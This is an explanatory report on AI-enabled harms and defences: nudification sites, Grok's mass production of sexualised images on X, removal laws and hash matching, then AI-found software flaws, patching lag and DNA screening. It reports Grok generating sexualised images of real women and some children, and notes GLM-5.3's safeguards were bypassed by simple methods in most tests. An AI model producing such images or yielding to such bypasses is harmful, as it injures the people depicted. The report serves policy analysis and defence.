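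The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, found 181 websites that digitally undress people in uploaded photographs. Most offer a few free images and then charge as little as $1 per image, according to ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from the UK in April 2026, two checked that users were over 18.

ISD had earlier counted visits to 31 sites in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tracks ten leading sites and published counts in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) and Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026).

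| Period | Sites counted | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 31 (ISD) | Almost 21 million visits |
| October 2025 | 10 (Indicator) | Over 10 million visits |
| Early 2026 | 181 (ISD) | Over 40 million unique visitors |
| October 2026 | 10 (Mantzarlis) | Over 38 million visits |

Traffic to the ten leading sites nearly quadrupled in a year, although the two top-ten lists may not include the same sites. Visits don't measure how many images were made, since some visitors leave without making any. Still, these figures show no sign that demand is falling.

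### Cases among school pupils

Once AI could make a fake nude from a single photograph, anyone with a social media account could become a target. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, some as young as 11, learned that boys they knew had shared fake nudes of them. Pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reported a similar case weeks later.

Surveys suggest that such cases are no longer rare. The US child-protection charity Thorn polled 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, 13% knew a victim, and 2% admitted making one. In a 2024 poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

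The 6% is the better guide to the number of victims, because a whole year group may hear about one incident. It could still be too low, since pupils may not know that a picture of them exists. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read requests for fakes on the message board 4chan and found that the targets included classmates, girlfriends, wives and colleagues. Most seemed to be private individuals.

A school can discipline a pupil who makes a sexual deepfake, but it doesn't control the app used to make the picture or the platform where it spreads. It also can't easily find out who has saved a copy.

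### Grok's images on X

For most of this history, people who wanted fake nudes had to look for a specialised tool. That changed in late December 2025, when users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs other people had posted by removing women's clothes or putting the women in bikinis. Grok's account posted the results publicly. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owned X, drew attention to the feature on 31 December by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

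Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). One AI model picked out images of women from 525,000 posts, a second judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand.

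The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled the result up to the estimated 4.6 million images that Grok had made:

**12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million**

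The same calculation gives an estimate of about 23,300 sexualised images of children, based on 101 in the sample. Because 101 is a small number, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

| Count | What it included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in 9 days |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or 3.0 million in 11 days |
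| AI Forensics, a European non-profit | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour for 24 hours |

The third count, from Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, covers the week to 1 January. The fourth is from Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times figure works out at about 8,300 images an hour, so two separate methods give similar rates.

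None of these figures is a count of NCII. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts and could not tell who had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted. Some users were editing pictures of themselves, and many images showed bikinis, not nudity. But the scale was far beyond that of earlier sites such as MrDeepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

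X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, it stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing, although Grok still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The standalone Grok app continued to undress people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The provider could have applied these limits before it launched the feature. It ran both the model and the platform, so it could also see what people were making.

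Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn write on the blog Techdirt that police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after reports from X. Victims are suing xAI, and xAI has sued one of its users.

### How a removal works

Suppose a 19-year-old student hears that a fake nude of her is on a social network in the United States.

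1. **Finding it.** She searches for the post or asks a friend for the link. The platform usually does nothing until she has found it.
2. **Reporting it.** She sends the platform the link, her contact details, a signature and a short statement that she did not consent.
3. **Checking.** A moderator or a program decides whether the request is complete, and whether the picture is intimate and shows her.
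4. **Taking it down.** The platform deletes the post.
5. **Looking for copies.** The platform computes a fingerprint of the picture and compares it with those of other pictures on its service.
6. **Complaining.** If the picture is still up after the legal deadline, she reports the platform to a regulator.

Fast removal matters because a post gets most of its views soon after publication. If half of a post's remaining views came in each 12-hour period, 94% would come in the first 48 hours. Any time that passes before the student learns of the picture adds to the delay.

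### Matching copies by fingerprint

The fifth step is *hash matching*. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. An *exact* hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, so it finds only identical files. A *perceptual* hash summarises how the picture looks, so small edits change it only slightly.

A simplified perceptual hash divides a picture into nine blocks and records a 1 for each block that is brighter than the median block and a 0 for the others. Suppose the student's picture has these brightness values, read row by row: 200, 180, 90, 160, 60, 40, 120, 100, 30. The median is 100, so the hash is 110100100.

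| Picture | Exact hash | Perceptual hash | Digits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 110100100 | – |
| Copy, slightly brighter all over | No match | 110100100 | 0 |
| Copy with a dark caption in one corner | No match | 110100010 | 2 |
| New fake made from the same photograph | No match | 101010100 | 4 |

A platform that accepts up to two differences would catch both copies but miss the new fake. Accepting up to four would also catch the fake, but it would match many unrelated pictures too, since two random pictures typically differ in about half their digits.

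PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta published in 2019, works on the same principle with 256 digits. Platforms commonly treat two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer digits. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128, so false matches are rare. But PDQ also treats a new fake of the same person as an unrelated picture, because the hash records patterns of light and dark, not who is in the picture. An app can produce a fake in another pose in seconds. Face recognition could link the two fakes, but a platform would then have to scan the faces of everyone who appears in an upload.

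The student can also warn other platforms without sending them the picture by using StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL. She selects the picture on her phone or computer, and her browser computes the hash on that device. Only the hash leaves the device, and nobody can reconstruct a usable picture from it. Participating platforms download the list of hashes, compare it with what their users upload, and review any match under their own rules.

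People under 18 can use a similar service from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Both services can block a picture before anyone posts it, which helps someone whose former partner is threatening to publish one. They help less with a deepfake, because the victim must first obtain a copy of a picture that somebody else made. They also can't block pictures on sites that don't take part, or in private messages that a platform can't read.

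### The Take It Down Act

Until 2025, US federal law gave platforms little reason to act on a student's report of a sexual deepfake. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or AI-made, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

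The duty covers social media, messaging services, and image and video sharing sites. Platforms must also remove "known identical copies". On a literal reading, they only need to match exact hashes, so the copy with a caption could stay up until the student reports it separately. The Act doesn't stop someone from making a fake and keeping it.

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X, reminding them of their duties. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on the day enforcement began, then sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to a Newsroom America report of 20 May. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to complain once 48 hours have passed. No penalty under the Act appears to have become public by early December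 2026, so its deterrent effect still depends on warnings.

### False reports and lawful images

Before the Take It Down Act passed, critics including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, objected that people could use it to remove lawful speech. The Act has no specific penalty for a false request, whereas someone who files a false copyright notice can face a claim for damages. It also lacks the counter-notice that people can file under copyright law to have a removed post restored. Platforms that remove lawful material in good faith are protected under the Act.

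This gives platforms a one-sided incentive. A platform that considers only money will refuse a doubtful request if

**chance of a penalty × $53,088 < value of keeping the post**

If a post is worth $1 to the platform, refusing a request to remove it makes financial sense only when the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 53,088. Most posts are worth less than $1, and checking a post costs money, so deleting on request is usually the cheapest policy.

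The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' advocacy group, had sought for years to make sharing such images a federal crime, but it opposed the Act's removal rules. It feared they would invite misuse and give victims false hope. Supporters, who included many victims' groups and several large platforms, replied that a delay harms victims far more than a mistaken deletion harms a poster. They also pointed out that the Act covers only intimate images of identifiable people and that removal requests must include a signature and a statement of good faith.

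The supporters' reply works well for most political speech, because a moderator can see in seconds that a video of a politician giving a speech contains no nudity. It works less well for adult performers, artists and couples in a dispute, because a moderator can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. False requests are therefore most likely to succeed against lawful sexual images. A counter-notice would reduce that problem without extending the 48-hour deadline, since the platform could remove the picture first and consider an appeal afterwards. The Act doesn't make platforms publish how many requests they receive or grant, so it is hard to know how often mistakes happen.

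### Testing whether platforms respond

Before the Act, *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) examined platforms' reporting procedures from the victim's point of view, on services ranging from social networks to pornographic sites.

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues generated 50 nude images of people who don't exist and posted them on X from accounts they controlled. They then reported half of the images through X's form for non-consensual nudity and half through its form for copyright infringement.

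| Type of report | Images reported | Images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 25 | 25, within 25 hours |
| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | 0 in more than three weeks |

The images were of the same kind, so the difference must come from how X handled the two types of report. US copyright law can make a platform liable if it ignores a valid notice, but X had no comparable federal duty for intimate images at the time. The experiment covered only X and took place before the Take It Down Act created that duty. Repeating it would show whether X now treats the two types of report alike.

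When CCDH checked again in January 2026, 29% of the sexualised images of children it had found in its Grok sample were still accessible. Such images are the easiest case for removal, since no consent could make them lawful. Outsiders may find these checks difficult to run. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research on the problem by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated systems.

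In October 2026 Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, published a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That is about one in six of the women, but the phrase covers very different situations:

| What the search found | Members affected |
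|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image, still online | 8 |
| A page about the member that links to a nudification tool | 22 |
| A named page, raw material or a request in a forum | 11 |
| A search result with no image to be found | 37 |
| A search result for a website that has been removed | 26 |

Some members fall into several groups. The researchers could confirm a live fake for only eight members, so "one in six" overstates how many have a fake online. But a search result that pairs a politician's name with a deepfake site can embarrass her even after the picture is gone. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines remove all results for websites that the authorities have seized.

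### Stopping the tools

Platforms can remove a picture only after somebody has published it. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has also banned AI systems that make child abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Companies may not sell or run such systems in the EU, and nobody may use them to make such material (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

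*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that general image tools can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection. What counts as adequate is not yet settled, and the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services.

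On the first day of the ban, Mantzarlis and a colleague checked the ten most visited nudification sites. Nine still opened in Germany and Italy, and the exception was a site governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

The reporters also uploaded a realistic AI-made picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. Most sites' main precaution is a box where users confirm they have consent, similar to the one several voice-cloning companies used. The test can't show what the sites would do with a real person's photograph, and the reporters suggest letting regulators test with real photographs that people have donated.

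It is too early to judge the ban after one day, but not every member state was ready to enforce it. A week before it took effect, three still lacked the legal basis for enforcement, according to *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (Grüne, 2026), a statement from Green politicians. Austria had not named an authority, 15 months after the deadline.

British law relies mainly on criminal offences. It is a crime to share an intimate image without consent or to create a fake one, even if the user never publishes it. Britain has also adopted a 48-hour removal rule and planned to ban the tools used to make fake images by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web. Banning apps does not remove the open-weight image models they run on, which other operators can build into new apps.

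In the United States, Minnesota also banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick, who condemns both the apps and Grok's images, thinks xAI is right that the law is far too broad. The EU partly avoids this problem by exempting tools with safeguards, so a company can lawfully sell an image editor if it takes precautions.

App stores can act without a new law. The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps made specifically for nudification in Apple's and Google's stores. ISD easily found nudification apps there in March 2026 using common search terms, perhaps because it included more general editing apps. By June, the same searches no longer returned them. Action by app stores will have little effect on nudification websites, because 52% of visits to the ten largest came directly and another 25% came through search engines.

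Regulators and companies have also pursued individual operators. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024, and Meta sued the company behind a network of such apps in June 2025. An Australian regulator's warning led one provider to withdraw three services from Australia, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. Those services had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australians.

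Action in one country may barely affect a site's business elsewhere. Italy's data protection authority barred the nudification site Clothoff from using Italians' data in October 2025, as MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reported. Clothoff's main address received 1.98 million visits worldwide that month, more than twice its monthly average earlier in the year. Many such sites take payment through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder to cut off their income.

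### Whether there are fewer fakes

The most careful study, by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, looked at three forums after two events in spring 2025 and found no fall. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later when a company it depended on withdrew its service.

The researchers used a *synthetic control* to estimate what would have happened without the events. For each deepfake category, they combined other kinds of pornography on the same forum, weighting them so that the mixture closely matched the deepfake category's trend before the events. They took any gap that opened afterwards as their estimate of the effect.

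| Forum | Average weekly gap until September 2025 |
|---|---|
| 4chan's board for adult requests | 3,294 more posts |
| Website A, deepfake section | 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors |
| Website B, AI-generated section | 103 more posts and 11 more newly active contributors |
| Website B, "Fakes" and "Celebrities" | No significant change |

The researchers labelled a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86% were requests for sexual deepfakes. They conclude that the events moved activity between sites without reducing it.

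The study provides stronger evidence that AI-made posts did not fall sharply than that the law caused them to rise. AI image tools improved throughout 2025, which would have increased AI-made posts relative to ordinary pornography even without the law. On Website A, the gap between the two began to open in March, before Congress voted. The data end eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so the study can't show whether the 48-hour rule works. The researchers found no sign that these forums were taking images down.

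### The work left to victims

Shultz and colleagues criticise European rules for depending on victims to find and report the images. The US Act largely depends on victims too. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a British sex worker who searches the internet for fakes of herself and found one on Google that showed her kissing a celebrity.

The amount of work a victim has to do depends on how many platforms share hashes. Suppose five versions of a fake each appear on all 12 sites where she finds it, and each report takes 15 minutes. She has to file 60 reports, which takes 15 hours. If eight of the sites use StopNCII, she can hash each picture once and file only 20 reports, which takes five hours. She still has to keep searching for new versions, and each one means another hash and up to four more reports.

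### The four dates for intimate images

| Date | Removal duty in the US | Ban on the tools in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Capability publicly available | June 2019, with DeepNude | June 2019 |
| Misuse documented at scale | October 2020, with Sensity's count | October 2020 |
| Defence in force | May 2026 | December 2026 |
| Fall in harm measured | None | None |

The adaptation lag is almost seven years for the US duty and about seven and a half for the EU ban. Counting from 2023, when easy apps were common enough to reach schools, shortens both by about four years. Neither rule was in force when Grok began producing undressed images of people on X. X's own restrictions took about two weeks and reduced the number of images Grok posted, but X controlled the feature. Most nudification sites belong to operators who earn money from each picture, so they have no comparable reason to stop.

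## Software and biological attacks: restricting access or preparing defences

A bank that refunds thousands of scam victims a year can learn from those cases which payments it should have held. Schools and email services can improve by studying what got past them. Learning from failures is a poor way to protect a power grid, or to protect people from an engineered virus, because a single successful attack could do more harm than a society can tolerate. Toner accepts that one such attack could kill thousands or even millions of people.

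Even a very good defence can fail if attackers try often enough. Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attacks, roughly the share of unwanted mail that Google says Gmail stops. If attackers make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.**

With spam, one success means one annoying email. With a pathogen, it could mean an epidemic.

Most attacks on software are not catastrophes, since a company with good backups can usually restore its files. An attack on a hospital or a water company falls between these recoverable attacks and a catastrophe. Software also has an advantage over biology because once someone fixes a flaw in a program, all its users can install the fix.

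### From a flaw to an installed repair

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner doesn't want. Repairing one takes six steps:

1. **Discovery.** A person or an AI model notices a possible flaw.
2. **Checking.** Somebody reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. **Reporting.** The finder privately tells the *maintainers*, the people who look after the program. Many are volunteers.
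4. **Repair.** The maintainers write and test a fix, called a *patch*.
5. **Release.** They publish a new version, often with an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of flaws.
6. **Installation.** Every organisation that uses the program updates its own copies, which remain vulnerable until then.

AI has greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity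 flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Large software makers are also repairing flaws faster. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a speech that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Smaller projects have fewer people to check reports and write patches.

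### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, when Anthropic expanded the project.

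Glasswing put Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer into practice, and the buffer lasted about five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August (ChinaTechNews, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026), and by early September anyone could download its weights. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

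GLM-5.3 also had weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

Anthropic has since widened access for defenders. In October 2026 it merged Glasswing with a programme for security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). It also recruited 11 firms to help defend the systems that run industrial machinery (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). That could help small utilities, which are unlikely to employ specialists in finding software flaws.

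### Finding outpaces fixing

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, meaning programs whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
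| Patch released | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Not counted |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without an outside check, so the rows are not a strict sequence. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

The security company VulnCheck judged Glasswing's results harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

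KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic's total is almost three times VulnCheck's. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only flaws labelled "fixed" in the ledger. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Anthropic and VulnCheck also both have a commercial interest in the subject, since VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

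The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing even by Anthropic's figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that the company had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, of which 97 had patches. Over the next 164 days it reported about 21 more a day, while maintainers released patches for about three a day. The share of flaws with patches rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without patches also rose, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of the unpatched reports were only weeks old in November, and others will turn out to be mistaken.

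### The burden on maintainers

Mistaken reports take up maintainers' time. Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy figure covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total. It also counts as correct any duplicates and any flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much worse experience. Of 34 Anthropic reports they had published by early November, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low-severity, and the other nine were still pending. One project's results don't establish the error rate for others, but they show how much work an unchecked report can create. Since late October, the maintainers have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of what they call an "avalanche" of reports.

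Projects can ask Anthropic to send them findings without waiting for an outside check. They hear about real flaws sooner, but they have to sort them from the false ones. KIberblick, which runs a small AI scanning service, says it checks every finding and supplies evidence that maintainers can reproduce. It reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, but such careful checking would be hard to extend to tens of thousands.

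Anthropic is also giving maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. From January 2027 it will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45 days, instead of 90 days for all, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Once a patch is out, it will wait another 30 days before sharing full technical details. It will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, including software in critical infrastructure.

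The old 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in that time. If the chance of someone else finding it is 5% in any 30 days, it is 14% over 90 days. If AI raises the 30-day chance to 30%, the 90-day chance is 66%, and keeping the flaw secret gives much less protection.

Anthropic says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no rate. Its ledger marks 1,654 of 7,349 entries as duplicates, which fits the claim, although some may be the same finding entered twice. A shorter deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, but it can expose users if a fix isn't ready in time.

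### Hospitals, schools and small utilities

A patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to research by Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. In December the NCSC advised patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

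Hospitals, schools and small utilities may take longer than average to install updates. A hospital can't always switch off a scanner when an update arrives, a school may share one technician with several others, and a water company may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a pump. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC also blames years of underinvestment, which it calls "tech on the cheap".

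For a single flaw,

**exposed time = day the patch is installed − day attackers find the flaw.**

In a hypothetical case, a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software on day 0. Checking the flaw takes 20 days, writing a patch takes 30, and the hospital needs another 90 to install it, so the hospital is protected from day 140. Attackers find the same flaw on day 60, which leaves the hospital exposed to them for 80 days.

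| Case | Patch installed | Exposed time |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | Day 140 | 80 days |
| AI cuts the repair to 5 days | Day 115 | 55 days |
| The hospital installs the patch in 14 days | Day 64 | 4 days |
| Attackers find the flaw on day 30 | Day 140 | 110 days |

Installing updates faster helps this hospital far more than repairing flaws faster. A browser that updates itself would already be near the third row, so better discovery tools help browser users more than hospitals. Another technician or a spare machine for testing updates might protect the hospital more than another thousand bug reports.

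Hospitals can also reduce the damage from flaws they haven't patched, including those nobody has reported yet. They can keep medical equipment off the public internet, separate it from office computers and practise working without it.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

In spring 2026, the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 flaws published in the CVE catalogue that year.

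VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic (0.45%), and considers this a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers found them, which was Glasswing's purpose.

In early November, British officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools built for security testing with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

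The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses rather than newly discovered flaws, but faster and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An organisation that installs every patch but leaves an old password in use could still be an easy target. The tools also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so they are easy to detect for now.

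The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI.) CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

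These warnings came from agencies that handle incidents, so they are good evidence that such attacks are happening. But they gave no count of attacks or estimate of losses, and did not show how much of the rise was due to open-weight models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out, as Blanco reported. This is somewhat reassuring, though investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

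### Screening DNA orders

Someone can get information about a pathogen from an AI model, but they still have to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and carry out difficult laboratory work. Defenders have a chance to intervene at each step.

One defence against biological attacks is to screen orders for custom DNA. Researchers send a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If either check raises concerns, staff ask what the DNA is for and may refuse the order. Screening works whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

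Nearly all flagged orders will be innocent, because scientists study dangerous organisms to treat and prevent disease. If a supplier flags 1% of 100,000 orders, its staff must investigate 1,000 orders, perhaps without finding a single attacker. The supplier pays for this work while everybody else gets most of the benefit, so a competitor that doesn't screen orders can charge less. A law requiring all suppliers to screen would remove that advantage.

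The United States entered 2026 without an act of Congress requiring every supplier to screen. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told officials that May to revise or replace the framework.

Screening against a list of known dangers is also less useful for new designs, and a national rule doesn't bind suppliers abroad. Equipment that lets laboratories make their own DNA raises the question of who should be allowed to use it. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, recommends screening people who seek access to advanced synthesis tools. He was replying to Chan's warning in *AI risks from non-state actors* that AI could help people without expertise to plan and make biological weapons.

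*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the best experimental evidence on that warning, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks, which suggests that knowing what to do was not their only difficulty.

However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the practical obstacles remain.

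If screening fails, other defences can limit the harm. Toner suggests better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. These would also help in a natural pandemic. But a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch, which strengthens the case for preventing biological attacks.

### Keeping dangerous models from spreading

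Toner sets out the usual argument for restricting access in five steps:

1. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
3. Enough people want to cause such harm that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them, and even one success could be catastrophic.
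5. Therefore the only way to manage the risk is to prevent widespread access to such models.

The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, defend the conclusion. Toner summarises their proposals as tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts the first four steps but thinks the fifth doesn't follow, because a capability that is expensive today will soon be cheap.

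Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also have doubts about the second step. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and that anyone can download them. Software became safer because defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan stress the practical steps that remain after someone has the information.

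Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with older tools is only partly convincing. Older tools found flaws, but an attacker still needed skill to exploit those flaws, whereas Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can build a whole attack. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the move to AI won't be smooth and that early internet attacks did serious damage before defenders caught up. They also agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended.

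The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the uncertainty instead justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release, because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. This is Kapoor and Narayanan's account of his argument, from their reply to one of his essays, and they note that he doesn't specify the measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They fear limits on AI would keep growing as models spread. Their main historical example is encryption, which the US government tried to restrict because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

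The encryption example shows that a government can misjudge a technology, but encryption could not by itself help someone make a pathogen. Acting before any harm occurs is easier to justify when the first failure could be irreversible. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified but want a higher standard of evidence for it.

### How each approach copes with a five-month gap

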